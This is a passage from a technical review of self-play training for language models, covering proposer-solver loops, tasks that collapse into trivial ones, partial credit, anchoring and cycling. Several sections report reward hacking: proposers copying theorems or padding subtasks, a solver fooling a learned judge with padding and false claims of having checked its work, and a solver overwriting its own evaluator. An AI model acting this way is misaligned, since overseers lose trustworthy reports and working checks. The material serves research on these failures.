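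At δ = 1 the number of substitutions equals the whole population and nothing changes, so this method can't restore lost contact either. Its changes can also be abrupt. In one run where the parasites had a very large advantage, an outlier pulled ahead until the gap reached 0.81, and the method then removed the six best of the 25 parasites at once. New outliers appeared later and the process repeated.

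Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022) ran a larger comparison in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest*, with 100 runs for each of 55 combinations of mutation bias in the numbers game. They included a version of reduced virulence that automatically adjusts v to move the average score towards a target.

| Method | Combinations in which every run kept contact | Combinations in which every run reached 100 ones |
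|---|---|---|
| Reduced virulence, fixed v | 11 | 18 |
| Reduced virulence, automatic v | 22 | 16 |
| Substitution of the fittest | 35 | 17 |

Substitution kept the populations in contact far more reliably, but the hosts reached the optimum no more often, so contact makes progress possible without ensuring it. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge saw a similar result on a more realistic problem, evolving meal and exercise plans. Automatic virulence kept contact more reliably than substitution, yet substitution produced better plans. A fixed v of 0.75 lost contact about as often as using no remedy, which suggests that a good setting for one problem may be useless for another.

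Substitution can't be applied directly when there is only one proposer, because there is no weaker proposer to copy. A developer could get part of the effect by pausing the proposer's updates, or by returning to an earlier copy of it, when solve rates fall too quickly. Training several proposers at once would make substitution itself possible.

### A single model that made its own tasks trivial

All these remedies assume that the danger is overly hard tasks. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite failure in a language model, whose tasks became too easy. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, for 200 steps in the style of Absolute Zero, using the same trainable weights to propose and solve tasks. The solve rate climbed until it was nearly perfect, while the programs the model wrote for itself became shorter and less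 nested, with fewer branches and variables. At step 5, a typical task involved a function that checks whether a word reads the same backwards. At step 50, it involved a function that deletes vowels. By step 100, one task's entire program was `return number * 3`.

That last example exaggerates the decline somewhat, because it is the simplest valid task from its step, while the earlier ones are of median complexity. But all four average measures of complexity also fell during training, even though the run would have looked successful on a graph of training reward.

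The reward formula doesn't explain the drift by itself. The reward was 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, except that unsolved tasks got 0 and invalid programs got −1. A task that every attempt solved therefore earned the proposer nothing. Creus Castanyer and colleagues blame "self-calibration", in which the same network writes a task and, through its own solve rate, judges how hard the task is. But the solve rate came from attempts that Python checked, so the model couldn't report an arbitrary difficulty.

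A more mechanical explanation is possible. Once the solver succeeds at nearly everything, all valid tasks earn the proposer close to 0, and the only large difference left in its rewards is between valid and invalid tasks. This favours simple programs, which are less likely to break. If the solver succeeds 90% of the time on some harder kind of program, each valid one earns 0.1, while an invalid one earns −1. The harder kind then earns less on average than a trivial program if more than one in 11 is invalid. Because the two roles shared weights, training the solver to answer with more certainty may also have made the proposer's output more uniform. The randomness of the model's outputs did fall to almost nothing, which the next section discusses from the solver's side.

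Sharing weights doesn't always lead to this drift. Zhao and colleagues' original single model, Absolute Zero, improved on outside benchmarks, and Pu and colleagues' single model did well for hundreds of steps with a strict gate. The PopuLoRA version trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. It also pooled all task types in one batch, whereas Absolute Zero used a separate average for each type. Either change might have made the drift more likely.

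### What a population adds to separate weights

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared that run with a population of four teachers (proposers) and four students (solvers), each with its own adapter on the same fixed model. At every step, a matching rule paired each teacher with one student, favoring pairs whose past results suggested a close contest. The teacher wrote tasks, the student attempted each one eight times, and the teacher earned the same reward as before, now calculated from that student's solve rate. Every ten steps, the algorithm replaced the weakest teacher and the weakest student, each with a new adapter made by perturbing a stronger one or combining two. Substitution of the fittest would instead have removed the strongest members of whichever side was ahead. In separate tests, new adapters like these took 10 to 20 steps of training to catch up with the ones they were made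 from.

In the population, programs became more complex throughout training, and the students' answers grew to about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 250 for the single model. Solve rates rose and fell repeatedly. Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret this as an arms race, though a cycle could produce the same pattern.

They also trained one teacher with one student, and this is the most informative run of all. The single pair already avoided the collapse, with no population on either side. Benchmark scores for the students, in percent, were as follows:

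| | Before training | Single model | One pair | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten benchmarks | 38.8 | 42.3 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 80.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 14.3 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 55.0 | 65.5 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 15.8 | 23.3 | 22.8 | 30.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.8 | 85.6 | 89.5 | 84.6 |

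On average, four pairs did no better than one. The population scored about 10 points higher on LiveCodeBench and nearly 8 higher on Minerva, but lower on most of the other benchmarks. Without LiveCodeBench, the single pair's average is about a point higher. The LiveCodeBench gain is probably real, because it is large and appeared in every member of the population, and harder, more varied programs are a plausible cause. But the gain could have come from meeting several opponents, from replacing weak adapters, or from more total training, and the comparison can't separate these effects. Eight pairs averaged 42.5, although that run had only reached step 100.

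The comparison with the single model also needs some care. In their main results, Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that the population's average beat the single model on every mathematics benchmark they measured, with an overall score of 38.2 against 34.1. But their detailed breakdown gives the single model 37.1 and puts it ahead of the population on two benchmarks, GSM8K and the 2024 questions from AIME, an American competition. They also stress that even the population's weakest member beat the single model, but its lead, 43.6 to 42.3, is smaller than the margin of 3.2 points either way that they give for the single model's average.

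Even more surprisingly, the teacher in the single pair averaged 44.9, almost as much as its student, although it was rewarded only for writing tasks. If practice on hard tasks fully explained the students' gains, the teachers should have lagged behind. Writing valid programs may itself be good practice in reasoning about code, or both roles may have learned something simpler, such as a more suitable answer format.

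The single model took 61 hours on eight H100 processors, four pairs took an estimated 80, and eight pairs an estimated 110. The increase is modest because all the adapters share one pass through the fixed model. The comparison is equal only for each adapter, since by the paper's own count four pairs used eight times as many attempts and updates in total. If a loop is drifting towards trivial tasks, separating the two roles is a sensible first step because it seems to deliver most of the benefit. A population is worth considering if the programs still lack variety.

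### Credit for part of a task

Choosing moderately difficult tasks doesn't help when the target tasks are long. An agent that has to find a contact's address in one app and place an order in another may fail every time at first, and a reward that peaks at s = ½ steers the proposer away from such tasks. Liu and colleagues kept long tasks useful by rewarding partial progress. They trained agents in three simulated environments: a household described in text (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and a collection of everyday apps (AppWorld).

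In one system, the proposer explores the environment, announces a task and then carries it out. It can mark subtasks along the way, and the software saves the environment's state at each mark and at the end. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the task's description. It gets a reward of 1 if it finishes in the saved final state. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of saved subtask states that it reached at any point. Because the proposer has already done the task, the final state is known to be reachable, which removes one reason for a solve rate of zero.

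With pass-or-fail rewards, a group in which every attempt fails is always wasted. With partial credit, it is wasted only if all the attempts complete the same number of subtasks. Let q₀, q₁ and so on be the probabilities that a failed attempt completes no subtasks, one subtask and so on. The chance of a wasted group of n failures is then

q₀ⁿ + q₁ⁿ + q₂ⁿ + …

With partial credit, even modest variation among failed attempts can make them useful for training. If 90% of failed attempts complete nothing and 10% complete one subtask, a group of 16 failures is wasted 19% of the time instead of always, as it would be without partial credit. Partial credit changes nothing if every attempt gets stuck at the same point.

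Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The figures are the percentages of benchmark tasks solved, with a 4-billion-parameter model in the first two environments and a 30-billion-parameter model in the third:

| Version | Household | Science | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes tasks without acting | 59.3 | 4.8 | 29.5 |
| Proposer acts first, no subtasks | 65.7 | 24.7 | 45.8 |
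| Proposer acts first, with subtasks | 84.3 | 42.9 | 59.7 |

In the apps environment, the full version came close to the 62.7 reached by ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. By the end of training there, 22% of the solver's attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% without subtasks. But Liu and colleagues point out that marking subtasks, the last step in the table, changes both the solver's reward and the kind of tasks the proposer writes, so the 14 to 19 points aren't all due to partial credit.

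The proposer's reward creates a new incentive to mark too many subtasks. It adds 0.3 for each subtask and 0.3 for each type of action used to R-Zero's difficulty reward, which is at most 1. Four subtasks therefore add more to the reward than perfect difficulty does, even if they aren't worth marking. In one example from late in training, the proposer logged in to a music app, looked through the user's songs and created an empty playlist, marking each step as a subtask, and then added four songs. The instructions ruled out counting logging in as a subtask, but the task still passed the gate.

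The same example shows a flaw in the solver's reward. An attempt that repeats those three steps and stops at the empty playlist has reached every saved subtask state, so the formula gives it a reward of 1, the same as an attempt that adds the songs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt can tie with a successful one this way. Capping partial credit below 1 would prevent such ties.

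The proposer doesn't seem to have relied mainly on padding. With subtasks, a larger share of its actions contributed to the final task, and tasks increasingly used information from earlier steps in later ones. In the apps environment, subtasks made little difference on simple tasks but helped a lot on those that needed the most operations, where wasted groups should be most common.

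## Keeping hard tasks useful outside the training loop

When its reward is based on the solve rate, the proposer gets the same reward for any two tasks that the solver passes equally often, even if one exercises a skill that programmers need every day and the other depends on a trick that never comes up elsewhere. The proposer will tend to write whichever kind reaches the right difficulty most easily. The solver can therefore improve at something useless even when every task is valid, every verdict is correct and every solve rate is close to one half.

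A solver can overspecialise in the coevolutionary sense, as in the numbers game, where abilities that nothing currently tests can decline unnoticed. Yoshiyama and colleagues list over-adaptation to a narrow range of generated tasks as one of two concrete risks to the stability of such training, the other being invalid or uninformative tasks. A gate against malformed tasks can't prevent overspecialisation, because the problem is the narrow range of tasks rather than a flaw in any one of them. Several systems from 2026 therefore use outside material, such as real bugs or unsolved problems, to anchor the proposer's tasks to abilities the developers want.

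### Bugs that no programmer would write

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs and to fix them. As proposer, the model edited a correct program so that at least one test failed. As solver, it had to make the tests pass again. The proposer earned the full reward if one to three of the four repair attempts succeeded. Failing tests prove that a program is broken, but not that a programmer would ever introduce that bug.

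Choi and colleagues built a benchmark of 127 programming tasks to see what the solver was learning. Each task had four broken programs: one with a bug planted by a person, one that a person made by editing a model's failed attempt, and two unedited failures, one from a weaker model and one from a stronger model.

Inside the training loop, the proposer's bugs became harder for a fixed solver and the solver repaired more of a fixed proposer's bugs, as planned. But on the benchmark, the solver's repair rate rose early and then fell, and it fell most on bugs that people had planted or edited.

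| Repaired, in percent | Planted by people | Edited by people | Weaker model | Stronger model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Only the solver learns | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Both roles learn | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Both learn, with anchors | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Ordinary self-play still finished above the starting model here, probably because the reported checkpoint was chosen using a separate set of tasks. But in another comparison in the same paper, ordinary self-play averaged only 20.9%, well below the starting model, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. So the drift seems real, but its size is uncertain. A version with separate weights for the two roles did no better in that comparison, at 19.6%. Separating the roles kept Creus Castanyer and colleagues' tasks from becoming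 trivial, but it apparently does nothing to make tasks realistic.

The anchor was a pool of 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. Choi and colleagues sometimes gave the solver a reference bug in place of a generated one. They also gave the proposer a small bonus reward when its edit resembled the five nearest reference edits more closely than its recent edits had. They measured resemblance by comparing vectors that a separate, fixed model produced from the edits. Mixing in reference bugs alone raised the average only to 29.5%, and the bonus alone raised it only to 30.9%, but the two together raised it to 36.1%. Even 50 reference bugs brought some improvement.

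Extra human data can't explain much of that gain, because the version in which only the solver learned had the same reference bugs mixed in. When Choi and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model directly on corrected versions of such bugs, its average fell to about 21%.

### Lemmas for unsolved theorems

Overspecialisation may take a long time to appear. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that earlier experiments were too short to show how far a proposer's tasks can degenerate. They worked in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check, and set out to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems. The solver, the proposer and a third role, the guide, all started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. A round of their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, runs as follows:

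1. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer sees the target and writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide scores each new theorem for its relevance to the target and for how cleanly it is stated.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it solves more than half the time.
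5. The proposer trains on (1 − s) × the guide's score. It earns nothing for a theorem that no attempt proved, or for one whose solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch.

The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. A complexity of 3 or 4 reduces the whole score to zero. A directly useful theorem with a simple conclusion and no spare premises gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Oddly, an irrelevant but tidy one still gets 3.

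After about 200 rounds, the solver had proved more targets than a model almost a hundred times its size, with 671 billion parameters, could prove in four attempts each. That comparison is generous to the small model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each target and got credit for any that ever succeeded. The fairer comparison is with the same small model trained by reinforcement learning on the targets alone. To estimate where each run would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved after C attempts,

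R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, M marks the midpoint and B sets the steepness. The ceiling with self-play was 7% higher than without it. Self-play also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning had never proved, although it had twice as many attempts to do so.

Removing parts of the method gave these results:

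| Version | Proposer sees targets | Guide | Proposer learns | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Fewer than without the guide, but more than plain reinforcement learning |
| No targets shown | No | No | Yes | No gain over plain reinforcement learning |

Showing the targets to the proposer mattered most. Without them, it still wrote many valid theorems of suitable difficulty, but training on those theorems did not improve performance on the targets.

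Without the guide, over 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions that were chains of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Adding an alternative to a true "or" statement can't make it false, so it can make a theorem harder to prove without making it unprovable, which may be why the proposer produced so many of them. The solver could train on far more of these theorems than of the guided ones, yet it proved fewer targets.

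The guide's effect on the number of targets proved is less certain. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve on random halves of its data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so they treat smaller differences with caution. The difference here is 1.6 points, but if both ceilings are equally uncertain, its standard deviation is also about 1.6 points. Refitting a single run also can't show how much a second run would vary. Still, the guided version led throughout training. The guide probably helps a little, and its advantage might grow in longer runs, since the chains of "or" only took over after about 4 million attempts.

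Freezing the proposer also prevented degeneration, but the solver soon mastered every theorem the proposer could generate, and the supply of useful theorems shrank. The frozen proposer was still worse than one that kept learning and degenerated.

### When the solver stops varying its answers

Even a well-guided proposer needs a solver whose attempts vary. Bailey and colleagues also trained the solver with CISPO, a group-based method like GRPO. The solver's entropy, a measure of how random its output is, fell quickly. The solver began writing nearly the same proof every time it tried a given problem, so it either always succeeded or always failed. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play with CISPO reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO alone.

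The tasks didn't cause this loss of gradient. Suppose a solver chooses between two approaches to a theorem with equal probability, and only one works. Its solve rate is 0.5. If it settles on one approach, the solve rate becomes 0 or 1, although the theorem is as hard as before. Adjusting the difficulty reward can't fix this. The same process may have contributed to the trivial tasks in Creus Castanyer and colleagues' single model, whose output also lost nearly all its randomness.

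With the update in step 4 above, entropy stayed stable during self-play but slowly declined when the solver trained on targets alone. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the two roles support each other, because new theorems keep the solver's output varied and that variety gives the proposer something to learn from. They suggest that group-based methods could still work with a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

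### Stepping stones to real programming problems

Unsolved problems can also guide the creation of programming tasks. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar et al., 2026) started with 601 LiveCodeBench problems and selected as "goalposts" 146 that a 7-billion-parameter model never solved in 100 attempts, even after several rounds of training. The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier variant, which enters training if its solve rate is between 0.3 and 0.7. The proposer then writes a harder version of that variant without seeing the goalpost again, and this version enters training if its solve rate is between 0.1 and 0.5. Hiding the goalpost is meant to stop the proposer from copying its surface features.

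On 216 later problems, the results in percent were:

| | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.6 | 29.7 |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5 | 31.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on real problems | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| Self-play with goalposts | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| Self-play with goalposts, plus real problems | 19.9 | 34.5 |

The lead over Absolute Zero within 20 attempts is five or six problems. It is also somewhat inflated, because Jana and colleagues used these same 216 problems to choose the best checkpoint from each of their runs. The Absolute Zero figure comes from one published checkpoint, which its developers chose using a wider set of benchmarks. Goalposts seem to make self-play about as good as training on real problems, and combining the two works slightly better than either.

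Across three runs, the solver solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once, but a goalpost solved at one checkpoint was often unsolved at the next. A simpler version that wrote one moderately difficult variant per goalpost also solved 11, while a version that wrote only hard variants solved 2. So the moderately difficult tasks seem to matter more for solving the goalposts than the two-step procedure does.

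The generated tasks show that a goalpost can constrain a proposer only loosely. In one goalpost, the task is to find how far someone in iron armour can walk through a grid with magnets that stop him. The easier variant, finding the largest open area in a maze, is a sensible simplification. The harder version allows diagonal moves and mentions "additional complex patterns of walls", but the walls don't change the problem. Jana and colleagues report that models often copy a problem's story instead of its underlying idea, and raise the difficulty by adding constraints. This resembles the chains of "or" in Lean. The method doesn't check whether a step leads towards the goalpost.

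### Rewarding tasks for the direction in which they push the solver

One could measure a task's usefulness directly by training a copy of the solver on it and testing the copy on the problems one cares about. A method called SOAR does this for groups of tasks, but the extra training is expensive. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the same quantity from gradients, the directions in which training would move the solver's weights. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on some reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the loss on the reference problems by approximately

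η × (g · g_ref).

This product also grows when g is merely large, so the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

reward = (g · g_ref) / (|g| |g_ref|).

The reward is 1 if the task pushes the solver in the same direction as the reference problems, 0 if it pushes at right angles to that direction, and −1 if it pushes the opposite way. Suppose the reference gradient, g_ref, is (1, 0). A task with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with g_ref and a cosine of 0.71. A task with gradient (3, 9) has a dot product of 3 but a cosine of only 0.32, because most of its gradient is perpendicular to g_ref. Only tasks that the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails can earn this reward.

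The first test used Absolute Zero's programming tasks, with 32 mathematics problems and their solutions as the reference. The proposer never saw those problems. Averaged over three runs, the cosine reward beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding benchmarks and by 2.7 on mathematics. The coding gain looks solid, but the mathematics gain is less certain because those scores varied widely between runs. Computing gradients also takes time, and at 69 GPU-hours for each method, the lead was about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

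In the second test, on Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems, the proposer learned to game its reward by copying. Here its prompt contained a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof supplied the reference gradient, so the easiest way to match the gradient was to repeat the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were close copies of the one in the prompt. In an audit of an earlier iteration, 77.5% were identical to it except for the names of theorems and variables.

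Bailey and colleagues' proposer had no such incentive because it saw *unsolved* theorems, and a copy of one will usually have a solve rate of zero and receive no reward. To discourage copying, *CompassPlay* multiplied the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the share of tokens that the new theorem has in common with the original. Close copies then fell below 0.5%. Rewarding novelty alone led to an average of 8 fewer theorems proved than rewarding difficulty, while rewarding cosine and novelty together led to 14 more.

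With both, the solver needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many targets as it had in 150 iterations with the difficulty reward. The lead in theorems was small: at iteration 150, the solver had proved 2,031 with both and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, in one run each. Progress is slow by that stage, so even a small lead takes a long time to close.

### More data without more to learn

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation of why loops stall. A model that writes its own tasks, answers and feedback is only transforming what its weights already contain. This can still help, because a task may be easy to write but hard to solve, and training on it can help the model do easily what it could previously work out only with effort. But a loop can also produce endless data from which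 the next version of the model learns nothing new.

They make this precise by asking how a learner of limited size and computing power would best describe the data X. It picks the model P that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the model's own description and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record what the model fails to predict. The length of the best model's description, called epiplexity, stands for learnable information. A thousand copies of one exercise score low on both terms. Random strings leave a great deal unpredicted but have almost no structure to describe, so they also have low epiplexity. A solver may find random strings as hard as a good puzzle, which is why difficulty is a poor guide to what a task can teach.

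Liu, Qi and colleagues measure learnable information by training a model on the data and adding up how much the loss on each example falls between when the model first sees it and the end of training. In an Absolute Zero loop with a 3-billion-parameter model, the amount of learnable information fluctuated widely from round to round instead of growing. Tasks asking for a program contained substantially more learnable information than tasks asking for an input or output. They conclude that a loop needs outside information that the proposer actively seeks, and a learner whose capacity grows along with the data.

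The experiments are small, and a fluctuating measurement doesn't establish that loops stall because they lack learnable information. The argument also has a gap, as Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge, because learnable information need not be useful for the task at hand. For example, a solver could learn a great deal about taking apart long "or" statements. Their measure might therefore detect a loop that repeats itself or produces noise but miss one that has overspecialised.

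### What an anchor costs

Self-play is appealing partly because it needs no human data. Anchors bring some back, though the amount can be small. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports using 1–5% human data to match or beat systems trained on far larger labelled datasets. Bailey and colleagues' targets need only statements, not proofs. But the guide also takes human work. Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the generated theorems, and wrote instructions telling the guide to penalise them. A developer in another field would have to repeat this process.

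That history also limits what the guide can detect. Its average score stayed high throughout training and the theorems stayed tidy, but long conclusions and chains of "or" are the faults it was instructed to check for. A proposer could develop another fault that the guide does not detect. The guide is a fixed judge, so it has the weakness that Plesner and colleagues observed in theirs, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would have to learn during training to help with the hardest problems. It is still easy to pair with a strict gate, and Pu and colleagues regard the two as complementary.

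An anchor also determines what the solver will be good at. Choi and colleagues found that a pool with only human bugs gave the best results on bugs planted by people (67.5%) but only about 11% on the two kinds of unedited model failure, compared with 21% for the mixed pool. A solver can also overspecialise in its anchor, and only a test from a different source will reveal this. The mixed pool came from the same four sources as the benchmark, whereas DebugBench is a separate collection of 1,340 faulty Python programs. On DebugBench, anchored self-play repaired 60.3% and ordinary self-play 58.7%, so the lead shrank from 7 points to 1.6.

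## Cycling and forgetting

In the numbers game, candidates could rotate like rock, paper and scissors, with each win bringing back an older strategy. Whether tasks and solvers can do the same depends on the verifier. If the verifier is fixed, an answer that passed early in training will still pass later, so an old task becomes hard again only if the solver has lost the skill needed to solve it.

### A cycle between two kinds of task

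Suppose a proposer can write tasks about text or graphs. In each round, it writes only the kind that earns more reward. Practice raises the solver's solve rate on that kind by 30 points, while its solve rate on the other kind falls by 30 points.

| Round | Text, at the start | Graphs, at the start | Proposer writes | Solve rate during the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | Graphs | 40% → 70% |
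| 2 | 50% | 70% | Text | 50% → 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | Graphs | 40% → 70% |

The proposer makes these choices under both Absolute Zero's reward and R-Zero's. In each round the solver gains 30 points on the kind of task it practises, but after two rounds its scores return to their starting values. Its average over both kinds stays at 60% throughout.

A solver that was good at both kinds of question would end the cycle, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where no move beats everything. The cycle continues only because training removes as much skill as it adds. If the neglected skill lost 10 points per round instead of 30, each skill would gain a net 20 points every two rounds until it neared the ceiling. If a skill decays only when the solver doesn't practise it, mixing the two kinds would stop the decay. *R-Diverse* mixes a small share of old questions into each round for this reason.

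The cycle can also stop before the model relearns a lost skill. Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward for tasks that no attempt solves, so if the solver's success rate on graph tasks fell to zero, the proposer would get no reward for returning to them.

In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) provide the most direct evidence from a language-model loop. They reran R-Zero and tested each round's solver on each round's questions, using reference answers from a separate model, DeepSeek-3.2. The third proposer's questions were harder than before, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. Difficulty oscillated, but this doesn't look like rock-paper-scissors cycling. Questions that exploited a recently lost skill would be hard for the latest solvers and easier for some earlier ones, whereas the fourth batch was easier for all of them. Later solvers didn't always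 do better than earlier ones on the same questions, which could be forgetting or noise.

Fan and colleagues explain the oscillation with a model in which a solver of ability φ passes a question of difficulty τ with probability σ(φ − τ), where σ is the logistic function. The proposer aims for a 50% pass rate. If φ is 0 and τ is 0.5, the solver passes 38% of the time, so the proposer makes its questions easier. But if the solver's next update raises φ to 1, it would pass the old questions 62% of the time, so the proposer should have made them harder. Fan and colleagues prove that the proposer's update lowers its next reward whenever the questions lie between the solver's old and new ability. They say that large learning rates aren't the cause, though smaller solver updates would narrow the range in which this happens. Their theorem covers only a single step, and a model with one number for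 ability can't describe skills that replace each other.

Their own method trains the proposer against a fixed solver, then freezes the proposer and trains the solver on the proposer's questions. Each model therefore trains against a counterpart that doesn't change, but the two no longer co-evolve.

### A verifier that forgets

If the verifier is also learning, the same answer to the same task can fail now and pass later, so training can cycle even if the solver loses no skill. Suppose a solver can fool the verifier by padding its answers with impressive detail or by falsely claiming to have checked its work. An honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, a trick the verifier misses earns 0.9, and one it catches earns 0.1.

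1. The judge misses padding, so the solver learns to pad.
2. Developers label a sample of recent answers, and the judge learns to catch padding.
3. The solver switches to false claims of checking, which the judge still misses.
4. Recent answers now contain many false claims and hardly any padding. The judge learns to catch the claims, and its ability to catch padding decays.
5. Padding earns 0.9 again, and the solver returns to it.

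Each update to the judge corrects a real mistake, but the solver's answers may never improve. Unlike a solver that returns to text tasks and relearns something about text, this solver relearns only a trick for fooling the judge.

Nobody seems to have reported the whole cycle in a language model. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) offers evidence for its first half, using a simple search in place of a solver. At each of 250 steps, the search tried 16 mutations of a program and kept the one that the verifier scored highest. Against a frozen learned verifier, it found an exploit within about 15 steps and stayed there, with a true score of 0.178. When real outcomes corrected the verifier after each round, the verifier began to score the search's programs about 0.10 too low. The true score reached 0.297 and was still rising, compared with 0.869 under a sound verifier. So a verifier can learn to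 penalize the current exploit, but the cycle also requires it to forget an old one.

Exploits do sometimes return. *Checking the Checkers* describes training in which the solver could overwrite its own evaluator. The solver's early attempts to cheat failed and it stopped, but it later tried again and succeeded. In one such case, the small model Phi-4-mini came to cheat in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of problems on the first try. The exploit returned there because the solver got better at it, rather than because the evaluator forgot anything.

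Training on recent answers helped Singh and colleagues' verifier, but the judge in the example forgets old exploits because it trains only on recent answers. A verifier probably needs both recent answers and examples of old exploits.

### Robots that rediscovered old strategies

Cycles are easier to observe when strategies compete directly. Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, evolved controllers for two small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but sensed only objects within 3 or 4 cm, and had blind spots at the rear on both sides. Each population had 100 members and evolved in simulation for 100 generations, with the best opponents of the previous ten generations as the test. Both sides kept alternating between two kinds of strategy:

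- Predators that chase catch prey that sit still near a wall.
- Prey that keep moving fast escape predators that chase.
- Predators that wait for an opening catch prey that keep moving.
- Prey that sit still are safe from predators that wait.

In the best of Nolfi and Floreano's ten runs, prey robots adopted fast movement at generation 21, dropped it after 15 generations, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98. Predators began waiting at generation 10, stopped after 28 generations, and started again at generation 57. The researchers also tested the best robots of each generation against the best opponents of all generations. Averaged over the ten runs, performance didn't improve with time.

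Some prey used a strategy that should have worked against both kinds of predator, like a solver that is good at both text and graphs. They waited until they sensed a predator and then moved off fast. But they sometimes noticed the predator too late, especially when it came from a blind spot. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a wide-angle camera, both sides improved significantly over the generations under the same selection rule. The cycling had happened partly because the prey couldn't refine either strategy any further. A language model too small to hold two skills at once might cycle for a similar reason.

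Drawing opponents at random from all earlier generations also reduced the cycling. But once the prey had cameras, robots evolved this way tended to lose to robots evolved in the ordinary way, although results varied a lot between runs.

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, call such cycles the most common outcome and distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents. Historical progress also covers earlier opponents, and global progress covers opponents in general, including ones never met before. They evolved predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, five times per method. Under ordinary coevolution, the robots never did significantly better against old opponents than against current ones.

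Their alternative method evolves 10 robots against 10 opponents for 100 generations, ranks them together with the original 80 robots by their results against all 80 opponents, and keeps the best 80. This filter removes robots that improved against their training opponents by getting worse against the rest. With it, historical progress continued to generation 130,000 for predators and 140,000 for prey, and global progress to 80,000 and 120,000. By the end, predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only 0.25 against current prey, so most of their improvement was not visible in the current scores. Five runs can't prove that the ordinary method made no progress at all, but the difference between the two methods is large. In language-model training, a comparable filter would accept an update only if the solver did no worse on tasks outside the current batch.

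### Programs that a language model writes

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one memory and try to crash each other. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote and mutated the programs. In each round, the researchers evolved a new program to defeat earlier winners, and they varied how many of those winners it had to face.

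The study counted a cycle whenever three winners beat each other in a circle. Testing new candidates against up to ten earlier winners, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Part of this reduction follows from the procedure, because a circle requires at least one earlier winner to beat a later one, and testing against more earlier winners selects directly against that.

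They also tested the winners against 317 human-written programs that the winners had never faced, which is a more informative measure. The share that a winner beat or tied grew over the rounds at every list length, including a list of one. Cycles and general progress can therefore occur in the same run. A single round against one fixed opponent produced specialists. On average, each specialist beat or tied only 28% of 294 human-written programs, but 96% of those programs lost to or tied with at least one specialist.

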